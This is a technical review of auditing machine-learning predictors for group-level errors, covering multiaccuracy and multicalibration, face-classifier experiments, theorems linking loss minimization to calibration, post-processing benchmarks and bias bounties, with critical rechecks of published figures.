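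Kim and colleagues audited a predictor they had trained themselves rather than one of these services. It was an Inception-ResNet, a type of image-recognition network, trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. Its error rate was 1.6% on the CelebA test photographs, but on PPB it was 9.9% overall and 39.8% for dark-skinned women, a pattern similar to that of the commercial services.

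Auditing the real services would have been harder. Buolamwini and Gebru report that in 2017 Microsoft and Face++ returned only "male" or "female", without a probability. Since Multiaccuracy Boost can't change a prediction of exactly 0 or 1, a client would have to invent a probability for each answer. Every face with the same answer would then start from the same probability, regardless of how confident the service's classifier was.

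The auditor was a ridge regression on the output of a variational autoencoder rather than on raw pixels. A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the image. Training one takes no labels, and Kim and colleagues trained theirs on CelebA. They used 855 of the PPB portraits for the audit and the other 415 for testing.

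The audit stopped after five rounds, by which point the overall error had fallen from 9.9% to 3.9%. The test set was small, so this was a drop from 41 mistakes to 16. Among the 88 dark-skinned women in the test set, mistakes fell from 35 to 11.

Retraining the last two layers on the same 855 portraits did better, leaving 9 mistakes, 6 of them among dark-skinned women. But retraining requires access to the network. The correction doesn't, and it removed 25 mistakes, compared with 32 for retraining. When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller audit samples, the gap narrowed, and with very few labels the correction could outperform retraining.

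Kim and colleagues used the other collection, LFW+a, to test whether an audit can also help groups that are rare in the audit sample. Only 21% of the people in it are women and about 5% are black. The researchers first fixed errors in its gender and race labels. After seven rounds, the error on women had fallen from 23.1% to 11.3%, about the same as with retraining. The error on black women had fallen from 20.4% to 8.2%, compared with 11.6% after retraining.

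The overall improvement on LFW+a is smaller than the paper reports. The paper says error fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but 4.1% is inconsistent with the error rates for women and men. If 21% of the people are women, with an error of 11.3%, and 79% are men, with an error of 3.2%, the overall error is 4.9%. Retraining achieved 3.8%.

### Did the correction do no harm?

The overall gain was small because the classifier made more mistakes on men after the correction. On the LFW+a test set of 6,880 photographs, the correction removed about 170 mistakes on women and added about 135 on men, a net reduction of about 35. On PPB, mistakes on men rose from one to four out of 230. That increase would be weak evidence alone, but the rise on LFW+a is far too large to be chance.

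On PPB, the initial predictor misclassified 40 of 185 women as men but only one of 230 men as a woman. The correction therefore raises the predicted probability of "woman" for faces with certain features, and some men who share those features are then classified as women too.

This also suggests a simpler remedy that doesn't need an auditor, which is to adjust one number by lowering the probability threshold for classifying a face as a woman's below 1/2. Kim and colleagues don't report how well this would have worked, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the auditor's ability to tell faces apart.

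These results are consistent with the "do-no-harm" theorem, which limits a group's final error to three times its initial error plus 4β. For men on LFW+a, three times the initial error is 2.1%. The remaining 1.1 points fit within 4β if β is at least about 0.003, which corresponds to an α of about 0.002 for a group this large. Kim and colleagues don't report the α they used, but a few thousand labelled cases can't verify a tolerance that strict. At α = 0.05, the limit for men would have been 27%.

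The name "do no harm" therefore suggests a stronger guarantee than the theorem provides. In ordinary language, it means that no group ends up worse off, but men did in both face experiments. Kim and colleagues write that the correction does not significantly affect groups on which the predictor was already accurate, which is hard to reconcile with an error rate for men that more than quadrupled on LFW+a. A client might still accept the higher error rate for men, since the gap between women's and men's error rates shrank from 22.4 points to 8.1.

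### Income and an invented disease

In the two experiments on records, the correction lowered the error in every group that Kim and colleagues report. One used the Adult dataset, a standard machine learning benchmark with 45,222 people once incomplete records are removed. The predictor, a neural network with two hidden layers, was trained on 27,145 of them to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, without using race or gender. The auditor used the same features for another 3,017 people. In each round, it fitted a decision tree at most five levels deep to the residuals. After 50 rounds, the error on 15,060 test cases fell from 19.3% to 14.7%.

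White men, who made up 63% of the people, accounted for more than four-fifths of this overall improvement, with their error falling from 24.9% to 18.3%. The error on black women was already low, which left little to correct, and it fell only from 4.8% to 4.5%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method can improve a mediocre predictor than that it can repair unfairness.

The predictor was probably mediocre. The auditor had no information that the network lacked, and it had a ninth as much data from the same population. A few dozen shallow trees still found a lot to correct, so the network had missed patterns it could have learned. Kim and colleagues concede that poor training of the initial models may explain some of their results, though they doubt that it explains all of them. A two-layer network is also tiny by current standards. A large correction to a small, undertrained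 model is weak evidence of how much an auditor would find to correct in a strong one.

The alternative in this experiment was also easy to beat. Kim and colleagues trained four networks from scratch on the audit sample, one for each combination of race and gender. This approach had the advantage of using each person's group, but the network for black women was trained on only about 145 people. Retraining the original network on its old data and the audit sample together would have been a harder comparison, but they don't report it.

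For the health experiment, Kim and colleagues took 60 characteristics of 40,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large medical research database, and invented a disease. Whether someone had it depended on a polynomial of their characteristics, which differed by group, with degree 1 for old women, 2 for young women, 4 for old men and 6 for young men. They trained a network on 32,000 people and gave a decision-tree auditor data on 4,000. Neither model's data included age or gender.

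The network did worst on old women, with an error of 36.8%, even though their disease followed the simplest rule. They were only 15% of the data, and the network was not told which people were old women, so it presumably fit the other groups' rules at the expense of theirs. The method is meant for cases like this, where the predictor's mistakes are concentrated in one group and have a simple cause. The correction lowered the error on old women to 26.5%.

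That still leaves more than a quarter of old women misclassified, although a linear rule would be enough for someone who knew their age and gender. The auditor had to infer the group from other characteristics, and it found only part of the correctable error. Knowing the group wasn't enough when data were scarce, either. A separate network for old women, trained on about 600 cases, had an error of 37.6%. Separate networks had a lower error than the correction in only one of the four groups, young men, and the difference was 0.3 points.

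The labels in all four experiments were about as accurate as labels can be. The disease labels were exact by construction, and annotators had checked the face labels carefully. This matters because an auditor cannot distinguish a mistaken prediction from a mistaken label. If annotators had often mislabelled dark-skinned women, the audit would have found a pattern in the residuals and moved the predictions towards the annotators' mistakes. Each task also had a yes-or-no answer, so computing a residual always took one subtraction. The experiments therefore offer no evidence about tasks where experts disagree on the right answer, or about systems that produce essays or computer programs.

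### Which features the auditor should see

The auditor on the health records lacked information, and an image auditor can have the same problem if its features leave out what distinguishes the group. Kim and colleagues tested this by repeating the face experiments with two other sets of features, taken from the last and second-to-last layers of the predictor itself. The network had learned these features to tell men from women, so they can omit whatever doesn't help with that task, possibly including the skin tone or lighting that would explain its failures, whereas an autoencoder's features have to retain enough information to rebuild the image.

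On PPB, the autoencoder's features did best by a small margin. Out of 415 faces, the corrected predictor made 16 mistakes with them, 18 with the last layer and 21 with the second-to-last. On LFW+a, the autoencoder's features were best for women, with an error of 11.3% against 13.6% and 12.6% for the other two, but worst for men. Kim and colleagues also rank them first overall on LFW+a, but that ranking relies on the doubtful figure of 4.1%. If the figure is 4.9%, the second-to-last layer is best, at 4.5%. Overall, the three sets of features appear to have worked about equally well, so a client without access to the predictor's layers can train an autoencoder instead.

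A much larger experiment supports the idea that outside features are better, though it used a different algorithm. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied methods that search for groups of inputs on which a classifier does badly. They built 1,235 test settings, each with a known group of this kind. In some, one type of object was rare in the training data. In others, one type was often mislabeled, or the classifier could learn a misleading shortcut, such as relying on the sky to recognize birds.

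They then ran their own search algorithm on different sets of features and looked at the ten images it ranked highest each time. With ordinary photographs and trained classifiers, the share of these images that belonged to the known group was nearly 15 percentage points higher with features from an outside network than with the classifier's own. The gap was much smaller for misleading shortcuts. This makes sense, because a classifier that relies on the sky has to represent the sky in its own layers. An auditor that uses only the predictor's features is therefore weakest when the predictor fails because those features leave something out.

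### Showing people where the predictor fails

An audit can also help people understand a predictor's mistakes. In each round the auditor returns a function h, and a large positive or negative value of h(x) suggests that the predictor's error on input x is large. A developer can sort the images by h(x) and look at both ends of the list. This doesn't require group labels, which developers often lack. For example, Kim and colleagues trained their predictor on CelebA, which has no race labels, so they could not measure its error by race on that dataset.

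Kim and colleagues tried this on the PPB test images. In the first round, the three highest-scoring images were all of women, both black and white, and the lowest-scoring ones were of men in suits. They suggest that the predictor may have learned to treat a suit as a sign of a man. In the second round, after one correction, the highest-scoring images were all of dark-skinned women. This agrees with the error rates, which were by far the highest for dark-skinned women. But confirming that requires PPB's labels, and a developer who has to rely on the images won't have such labels.

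Multiaccuracy Boost did less well when Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it and three other existing methods on their 1,235 settings. None of the four found the known group in more than 23% of the settings, while the researchers' own method, Domino, found it in 36%. They also gave all the methods the same outside features to compare the search algorithms alone. For rare groups and groups with wrong labels in ordinary photographs, about three of the top ten images from the best existing method belonged to the right group, compared with more than six for Domino. For misleading shortcuts, a trivial baseline that sorts cases by label and prediction beat Domino.

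The corrections can still work despite these numbers. To improve a predictor, h only has to correlate with the residual, and a function that mixes parts of several groups can do that. But the top images inform a person only if they share something the person can recognize and name, and Multiaccuracy Boost selects only for correlation.

Even when the images seem to have something in common, people often draw the wrong conclusion. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images on which an object-recognition model did badly. Some sets came from Domino, some from another search method called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's mistakes. The students described where they thought the model failed, for instance on broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected other images that fitted each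 description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on that type of object overall.

Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct: 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was clearly more than chance. All three students who saw the same set agreed on a description for only a quarter of the sets from the two search methods. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two methods' sets overall.

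Johnson and colleagues did not test Multiaccuracy Boost, but the interpretation of the men in suits is the same kind of guess from a handful of pictures. The low scores could reflect the suits, short hair, or the predictor's near-perfect accuracy on men. A developer could test the suit explanation by collecting photographs of women in suits and counting how many the predictor classifies as men.

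## What passing an audit means, and whether trained models already pass (2021–2025)

An audit can show that repayment forecasts are right on average for a group, but a lender decides about one applicant at a time. It is unclear what makes a forecast of 0.7 right for someone who will repay or default only once. If the forecast used just a few facts, such as age band and occupation, 0.7 could be the share of repayers among applicants who match on those facts. But modern models use so many details that each applicant may match no one else. We could instead suppose that each applicant has a true probability p\*(x) of repaying, but p\* might be 0 or 1 for everyone, and we can't determine from outcomes alone whether it is.

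Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, replaced this question with one that data can answer. They compare two worlds with the same applicants. In the real world, each applicant x has the real outcome y. In the modelled world, a coin that lands on 1 with probability f(x) decides the outcome, ỹ. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, call the second world "Optimistica", because the predictions are correct there by definition. The predictor f is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test A in a chosen class,

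|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε

so that no test gives noticeably different results in the two worlds.

### Four levels of access

How demanding this is depends on what the tests can see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program's forecasts of five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with outcomes from one of the two worlds, and its tests can have four levels of access to the program:

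1. With no access, a test sees the patient's file and the outcome.
2. With sample access, it also sees the program's forecast for that patient.
3. With oracle access, it can also query the program about other patients, such as a copy of this patient who is ten years older.
4. With code access, it can also read the program itself.

Multiaccuracy is the lowest level. To see why, take a test A(x, y) that has no access. Because y is either 0 or 1, we can write the test as

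A(x, y) = A(x, 0) + y · (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))

The first term doesn't involve the outcome, so it is the same in both worlds. Call the bracket c(x), which lies between −1 and 1. Since ỹ equals f(x) on average, the difference between the two worlds is E[c(x) · (y − f(x))], which is the quantity in the definition of multiaccuracy. Conversely, any group gives a test that returns 1 when the patient belongs to the group and survives. "No access" means only that the tests don't take the forecasts as input. The auditor still needs the forecasts to compute the residuals.

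With sample access, c can depend on the forecast as well as the file, and the requirement becomes equivalent to multicalibration. The earlier predictor forecasts 1 for half of a group and 0 for the other half, though every member has an even chance of surviving. A test without access can't distinguish the real world from the modelled one, because half of the group survives in both. A test with sample access can distinguish them by checking for patients who died despite a forecast of 1, since these make up a quarter of the group in the real world and don't exist in the modelled one. Multiaccuracy Boost falls between these two levels because of its split.

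At the two lower levels, a fairly small predictor can always pass, much as in the 2009 theorem. If the tests are circuits of size s, the predictor's size is O(s/ε²). If each test can query the predictor q times, the bound becomes s · q^O(1/ε²). For ten queries and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the factor multiplying s rises from 100 to 10^100. The bound for code access is larger still. Dwork and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if counting cliques in graphs is as hard as they assume.

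Some predictors therefore pass every test that uses only past forecasts but fail a test that queries the predictor. Dwork and colleagues see this as scientific support for the political demand that auditors of risk scores be able to query the program, not just inspect its past predictions.

### Honesty relative to a checker

Passing an audit means only that the auditor's tests cannot refute the predictor's probabilities using real outcomes. Individual forecasts may still be wrong. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no test in the auditor's class can tell which are which. A forecast of 1/2 for everyone passes, even though it is wrong for every patient. If a new blood test later separates the two halves, an audit that uses it will reject the same forecast, although neither the predictor nor the patients have changed.

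Passing an audit also doesn't show that the program used all the information it had. If its developers could tell the two halves apart but made it return 1/2 for everyone, a board without the blood test would not notice.

For making decisions, forecasts that pass an audit can still be nearly as good as the true probabilities. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the forecasts have a calibration error of at most ε, meaning that they differ from outcome frequencies by at most ε on average. Collina and colleagues show that a doctor who takes every forecast at face value and picks the best action for it gets an average payoff at most 2ε below that of any other rule based on the forecasts alone. In Optimistica, where the forecasts are the true probabilities, taking them at face value is the best possible rule. Any rule's average payoff differs by at most ε between Optimistica and the real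 world, and comparing two rules uses this bound twice, once for each rule.

Multiaccuracy alone gives no such guarantee, because its tests don't take the forecasts as input. With the predictor that returns only 0 and 1, the doctor would treat 50% chances as certainties. Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't cover a doctor who has other information about the patient, since a better rule might combine that information with the forecast.

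### Why training may already remove the errors

A strong predictor might not need an audit. Each audit correction lowers the squared error, but training also lowers the error, so training should have been able to remove any pattern in a large network's errors that a small network could find.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved a formal version of this intuition in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. Let f be a network with n nodes, and let c be a test with k nodes that takes both x and f(x) as inputs. If c detects a violation of size β, one additive correction with clipping lowers the squared error of f by at least β², as before. The corrected predictor is itself a network with n + k + 2 nodes, of which n compute f, k compute c and two do the clipping.

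If training came within ε of the lowest squared error possible with n nodes, and k + 2 more nodes would lower this minimum by at most α, then β² is at most α + ε. No test with k nodes can therefore reveal a violation above √(α + ε). Because the tests can use f(x) as an input, the trained network is multicalibrated as well as multiaccurate. The argument doesn't require f to be close to p\*.

The condition on α fails for some sizes, at which a few more nodes would lower the minimum a lot. There are at most (k + 2)/α such sizes, because the minimum never rises as networks grow, starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0. For tests with 100 nodes, a tolerance of 0.05 and perfect training, α is 0.0025 and the limit is 40,800 sizes. These could include every network with fewer than 40,800 nodes, but they are at most 1% of the sizes up to about four million. A developer can avoid them by choosing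 the size and the weights together, with a penalty of α/(k + 2) for each node.

Such exceptions occur for simpler predictors. Suppose the label is the majority vote of 101 random bits and the predictor uses any 96 of them. The predictor has no information about the other five bits, so a test that takes their majority finds a violation above 0.07, however good the predictor is. Błasiok and colleagues use examples like this to prove that the bound on the number of exceptions is tight up to a constant factor for predictors limited in how many inputs they use. They don't know whether it is also tight for neural networks.

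The argument applies only to types of model that can incorporate their own corrections. A logistic regression can't do this in general, and the best one may not even be calibrated. But it is multiaccurate for its own features, because at the minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the average product of each feature and the residual is zero. The same is true of the last layer of a network. On the population used for training, a linear auditor that uses only the last layer's features will therefore find nothing to correct unless that layer was incompletely trained or overfitted, which is another reason to give an auditor outside features.

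Błasiok and colleagues call their model of training highly unrealistic. It assumes enough data and computing power to get close to the lowest loss that any network of the given size could achieve on the whole population. The theorem doesn't establish whether stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, gets that close. It also covers only the population on which the loss was low, so it wouldn't apply to the errors that Kim and colleagues' face classifier, trained on celebrity photographs, made on the parliamentary portraits.

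Błasiok and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that training for accuracy alone makes a model fair. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, and it doesn't protect groups that can't be identified from the inputs. They also argue that developers who care only about accuracy have a reason to welcome an audit, since correcting any violation it finds lowers the loss.

### From yes-or-no outcomes to text

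Language models predict text, which has far more than two possible outcomes. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended outcome indistinguishability to such cases, where the predictor has to describe a whole distribution. A predictor that can express only distributions of the wrong shape may be unable to pass an audit. For example, when real outcomes are far from a bell curve, some efficient test can always distinguish them from draws from a bell curve.

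Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved a counterpart of the loss-minimization theorem for text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its training loss is the average cross-entropy. The tests, called distinguishers, read a document up to some point and then the next k tokens, which come either from the real document or from the model. For recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running state, the theorem shows that minimizing the next-token loss, without finding or training a distinguisher, is enough to produce a network whose output no distinguisher of limited size and running time can tell from the training text with an advantage of more than ε, averaged over positions.

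The proof has the same structure as the one for yes-or-no labels. Suppose a distinguisher returns 1 more often for the model's text than for real text, and the difference is a. For every k-token continuation where the distinguisher returns 1, the correction multiplies the model's probability by e^(−a). It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Applied to successive blocks of k tokens, this correction lowers the loss per token by at least a²/(4k). It is similar to the multiplicative step in Multiaccuracy Boost.

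A somewhat larger network can carry out this step. So if no network of that larger size can lower the loss by more than ε²/(4k), no distinguisher has an advantage above ε. Some sizes are again exceptional, but a size chosen at random from a large enough range avoids them with probability at least 0.9.

Cao and Vempala give the example of training text made up of correct algebraic derivations. If a small network can check a derivation of up to k tokens, a model that minimizes the loss must produce derivations that almost always pass the check. Being indistinguishable from the training text doesn't guarantee correctness. If a tenth of the training derivations were wrong, about a tenth of the model's would be too.

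The model may have to be much larger than the distinguishers that check it. Its size is of order k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the largest distinguisher, and doesn't grow with the length of the document. For windows of k = 10 tokens and ε = 0.1, this is about a million times ℓ + 10, ignoring constants. Running time is a more serious obstacle, because the correction sums probabilities over every possible k-token continuation, and the bound on the time grows exponentially with k.

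Some of this computation seems unavoidable. Suppose every document gives a large random number followed by its prime factors. A small checker can multiply the factors and confirm that they are prime, but finding them is believed to be intractable. A language model with realistic computing time would therefore fail a test that is easy to run. So the theorem doesn't show that real language models already pass the tests of every small checker. It also assumes that training minimizes the loss exactly, and it covers only continuations of documents like those in the training data.

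### What happened on nine datasets

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, measured how close trained models come to multicalibration in practice. They used five datasets of records, two of images and two of text, each with about 11,000 to 450,000 cases. For each dataset they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as black women, or online comments that mention Muslims. Every group had at least 0.5% of the cases. They measured a smoothed calibration error in each group and reported the worst.

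This is a test of multicalibration, but it is also relevant to multiaccuracy because a group's average bias can't exceed its calibration error. It covers only named groups, and an auditor that searches for groups might find others.

Hansen and colleagues compared models trained on all the available data with models trained on only part of it, with the rest reserved for post-processing. They tested the 2017 multicalibration algorithm and a newer family of algorithms based on two-player games. Across the five sets of records, they ran these algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 trained models.

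Post-processing helped little on four of the five datasets for small neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. On data about US households' medical visits, the neural network's worst-group error was 0.086 without post-processing and 0.076 with the better algorithm, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On the income, bank-marketing and credit-card data, the gains were between 0 and 0.01. On the fifth dataset, 114,000 Texas mortgage applications, the error fell by between 0.03 and 0.07. The paper's summary omits this exception and states that post-processing doesn't help simple neural networks on tabular data.

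Post-processing helped much more with models that are usually badly calibrated. For naive Bayes, a simple method that treats all features as independent, the worst-group error on the medical data fell from 0.287 to 0.104. But on these data, the results after applying the 2017 algorithm are identical to three decimals for all six types of model. One of the settings Hansen and colleagues tried gave all the data to post-processing and left none to train the model. If that setting performed best, the results would be identical, and the algorithm would have replaced naive Bayes instead of correcting it.

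Larger networks on images and text gained more. The tasks in the table are detecting tumors in tissue images (Camelyon17), hair color in photographs (CelebA), toxic online comments (CivilComments) and positive product reviews (Amazon Polarity). Isotonic regression is a much simpler correction that replaces each prediction with a frequency estimated from held-out data. It keeps the predictions in the same order and ignores groups.

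| Data and model | Worst-group error, no post-processing | After the 2017 algorithm | After isotonic regression | Accuracy before and after the 2017 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, vision transformer | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 96.5%, 97.8% |
| Camelyon17, DenseNet-121 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 97.4%, 97.0% |
| CelebA, vision transformer | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.057 | 92.0%, 92.6% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.051 | 94.5%, 93.4% |
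| CivilComments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 91.5%, 91.5% |
| Amazon Polarity, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 | 86.7%, 84.8% |

The 2017 algorithm clearly reduced the worst-group error in five of the six cases. The exception, ResNet-50 on CelebA, had the lowest initial error. Isotonic regression helped in four cases and did best on CivilComments. Since it doesn't use group information, much of the error it removed must have been general miscalibration. It made no difference for DenseNet-121, but the 2017 algorithm removed more than half of that model's error, so that error probably depended on the group.

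The larger networks needed more help, even though the loss-minimization theorem favors large networks. Hansen and colleagues suggest that parts of these networks don't capture the relevant groups well enough. Overfitting could also play a role, because the theorem requires a low loss on the whole population and large networks often fit their training data much better than new data.

Errors of this size don't contradict the theorem. A calibration error of 0.08 in a tenth of the population is a violation of only 0.008, which is 0.000064 when squared. A network can therefore have this calibration error even if its squared error is only 0.000064 above the minimum. Few developers would notice such a small difference in the average loss, but auditing the group directly can reveal the calibration error.

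### What the held-out data cost

Cases set aside for post-processing can't be used to train the model. On the mortgage data, the neural network's worst-group error was lowest when Hansen and colleagues held out 40% of the training data, but its accuracy was highest when they held out 10%. Holding out 40% instead of 10% lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

Reusing the training data avoids having to hold data out, but it is risky because a network that fits its training data closely leaves few errors there for an auditor to find. On the mortgage data, reuse worked about as well as holding data out for nearly all models. On the credit-card data, the worst-group error was 0.05 to 0.1 higher with reuse for many models. The algorithms were also very sensitive to their settings, and trying all the settings for one model took one to two hours with about 100,000 held-out cases. Hansen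 and colleagues therefore recommend trying isotonic regression or a similar method first.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon trace part of the difficulty to rounding. Standard multicalibration algorithms sort predictions into bins in every round and correct each bin separately, so narrow bins contain too few cases. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) avoids this by adding many small decision trees to the original predictor and rounding only at the end. Its experiments include images and text because Hansen and colleagues had found little improvement on records. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) supports the broader pattern that post-processing helps most where initial errors are large. In its experiments, models trained on imperfect labels started with larger violations and improved more.

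The trade-off between training and auditing matters to developers, who can use each labelled case for either purpose. A client who buys predictions can't add cases to the provider's training data, so using them for an audit doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. The client's cases may also come from a different population, as the parliamentary portraits did. The benchmark doesn't cover this situation. Camelyon17 and CivilComments come from a collection designed to study shifts between populations, but Hansen and colleagues shuffled the training and test cases together. Their models were therefore tested on the kind of data where training had the best chance of removing errors before an audit.

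## Auditors who know something the model does not (2022–2026)

Training can remove only the errors that are detectable from a model's own inputs, so an auditor with other information may find errors that training could not have fixed. An auditor can be weaker than a predictor because it has less computing power, as when a small decision tree audits a large network, or because it has less information about each case. An auditor with very little computing power can still have more information than the predictor.

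Suppose 70% of a lender's applicants repay, and nothing in their files helps predict which ones. The best forecast from the files is then 0.7 for everyone. An auditor with the same files will find no violation, however much computing power it has, because the residuals average zero for every kind of file.

Now suppose a clerk at the branch knows which applicants have just lost their jobs. These applicants are 20% of the total, and 30% of them repay, compared with 80% of the rest. For a test that equals 1 for applicants who lost their jobs and 0 for the others, the violation is 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.08, so the predictor fails an audit at α = 0.05. Correcting the forecasts to 0.3 and 0.8 for the two groups lowers the squared error from 0.21 to 0.17. The clerk's rule uses only one yes-or-no fact, but it improves a predictor that was optimal on its own inputs. The corrected predictor needs that fact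 as an input, so the lender now has to find out whether each new applicant has just lost their job.

The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues covers only tests that use the network's inputs and output, so it gives no reason to expect a well-trained network to pass the clerk's test. Features from an outside network are a less clear case. The outside network computes them from the same pixels, so they add no information about a particular photograph, but they reflect what that network learned from other photographs. The same is true of outside representations in models that predict another model's loss.

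### Bias bounties

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) propose paying people to find groups on which a predictor does badly, much as software companies often pay outsiders to find security bugs. Anyone may submit a pair (g, h), where g is a rule that picks out a group and h is a model that predicts better than the current predictor f on that group. The accuracy of h outside the group doesn't matter.

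A submission needs both g and h. Without g, participants could submit a list of the predictor's mistakes, which any imperfect predictor has. If they didn't have to supply h, they could submit a group like blurry photographs, where the error is high but nobody can lower it.

The organizer checks each pair on labelled cases that the participants can't see. Let μ be the group's share of the population and Δ the amount by which h lowers the average loss within the group, where losses lie between 0 and 1. The organizer accepts the pair if μΔ is large enough, so small groups count for less, as in multiaccuracy.

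From then on, h predicts for the group, and the old predictor predicts for everyone else. After several acceptances, the predictor is a decision list. To score an applicant, we use the model for the most recently accepted group they belong to. If they belong to none of the accepted groups, we use f0.

Each accepted pair lowers the loss by Δ inside the group and changes nothing outside it, so the total loss falls by μΔ. If μΔ is at least ε for every accepted pair, the process ends after at most ℓ/ε acceptances, where ℓ is the initial loss. For example, with an initial loss of 0.2 and ε = 0.01, at most 20 pairs can be accepted. If the organizer pays in proportion to μΔ, they can also calculate the maximum total payout in advance.

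In practice the organizer can only estimate μΔ, and participants learn a little about the hidden cases from every decision. After enough attempts they could fit the noise in those cases. Limiting the number of acceptances protects against this. The organizer accepts a pair if the measured μΔ is at least 3ε/4. With enough hidden cases, every accepted pair lowers the true loss by at least ε/2, and every rejected pair would have lowered it by less than ε. At most 2/ε pairs can therefore be accepted, which limits the number of possible sequences of acceptances and rejections, and so the number of different pairs that participants could submit in response.

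For U submissions and a failure probability of δ, the number of hidden cases required is

65 · ln(2U/δ)/ε³

Checking a thousand times as many submissions therefore requires only modestly more data. Globus-Harris and colleagues conclude that a relatively small hidden set can support a very long program. But with a million submissions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the formula requires about nine million cases. They mention that adding noise to the checks would reduce this by a factor of √(1/ε), or about 4.5 here, but the program would still need about two million cases.

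### Repairing earlier groups

Groups can overlap, so an update for one group can hurt another. Suppose the organizer accepts a model for the self-employed and later accepts one for people under thirty. The newer model may be better for people under thirty as a whole but worse for the self-employed among them.

To prevent this, the organizer tests every earlier version of the predictor on every group accepted so far after each update. If an earlier version does better on the self-employed by enough to pass the usual check, the organizer adds an entry at the front of the list that sends them back to that version. The entry is a pointer, so the list doesn't store a second copy of the old version. Each repair also lowers the total loss and counts towards the limit of 2/ε acceptances.

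With repairs, the loss on an accepted group never rises more than ε/μ above its lowest earlier level. For a group with 5% of the population (μ = 0.05) and ε = 0.01, this allows an increase of 0.2. The allowed increase goes to zero with ε, whereas the "do-no-harm" theorem for Multiaccuracy Boost allows a group's error rate to triple even when the audit is perfectly strict.

The final predictor can also depend on the order of the submissions. In an experiment with employment records from New York State, Globus-Harris and colleagues submitted the same 11 demographic groups in two different orders. The overall error differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error for black people differed by 6.5 points.

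When nobody can find another valid pair, either the predictor is the best possible one for its inputs or none of the participants can show that it isn't. But g and h have to use the same inputs as f. The clerk who knows about lost jobs could not submit a valid pair, because the files don't record job losses. Participants' knowledge can still guide them to the right part of the data, and h may have learned from data that the organizer lacks. If the predictor's error on a group stays high despite many attempts, the organizer probably needs to collect better information about that group.

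### What student teams found

Globus-Harris and colleagues first tried the idea with 83 students in 36 teams. The best teams combined their own exploration of the data with automated searches. One successful team got 15 updates accepted and lowered the error from 28.0% to 16.7%. Almost all of this reduction came from the first two updates, one for men and one for women. These two groups cover everyone in the dataset, so the team had replaced a poor initial model. The other 13 updates lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points.

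*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger competition that started from a better model. 139 students in 45 teams had about a month to improve income predictions for people in the southern United States. The data covered 485,906 people, with 21 features each. Every submission went both to a shared model, which began as a fairly accurate ensemble of decision trees, and to the team's own model, which began as a tree with a single split.

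The teams made 6,914 submissions. One team automated a brute-force search that accounted for 3,137 of them and accidentally blocked the server for everyone else. The shared model accepted only 20 updates, from 11 teams, and a single team made the first seven.

The shared model ended with a test error of 17,010.49, compared with 17,012.32 for the best team's own model. The paper calls these figures squared errors, but for incomes of up to $100,000 they make sense only as root-mean-square errors in dollars, the measure named in the students' assignment. The shared model was therefore better by less than two dollars. This difference could easily be chance, especially since the models often disagreed about individual people, so it is weak evidence that pooling many auditors' discoveries beats one good team.

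The results without the brute-force team are better evidence that human judgment helped the search. For updates to the teams' own models, the acceptance rate was 25.8% for groups that students chose by hand and 13.6% for groups from automated methods. Only three of the 19 remaining updates to the shared model came from automated methods.

The students' background knowledge also misled them. When they used sex to define a group, they chose women 96% of the time, often because they expected discrimination to affect women's pay. But a model trained on everyone can learn that women earn less and predict their incomes accurately, so a group's disadvantage doesn't show that the predictor is wrong about it. Another 95 submissions used data on hearing difficulty, and all of them selected people who had none. The students may have misread the census coding, in which 1 means yes and 2 means no.

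Outside the classroom, Twitter's 2021 bounty on its image-cropping algorithm lasted a week and had human judges who read written entries. Judges can consider harms that don't appear as a higher loss on a group, but their decisions don't automatically repair the model. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reviews the research on bias bounties, including the concern that a company running its own bounty has a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the results.

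### Cases that models cannot tell apart

A doctor who examines a patient has information that is hard to give to a model. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) test whether an expert's judgment adds anything to a whole class of models, even if the expert is less accurate overall.

They begin by looking for sets of inputs that the models cannot tell apart. A set S is α-indistinguishable if, for every model m in the class,

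|Cov(m(x), y)| ≤ α

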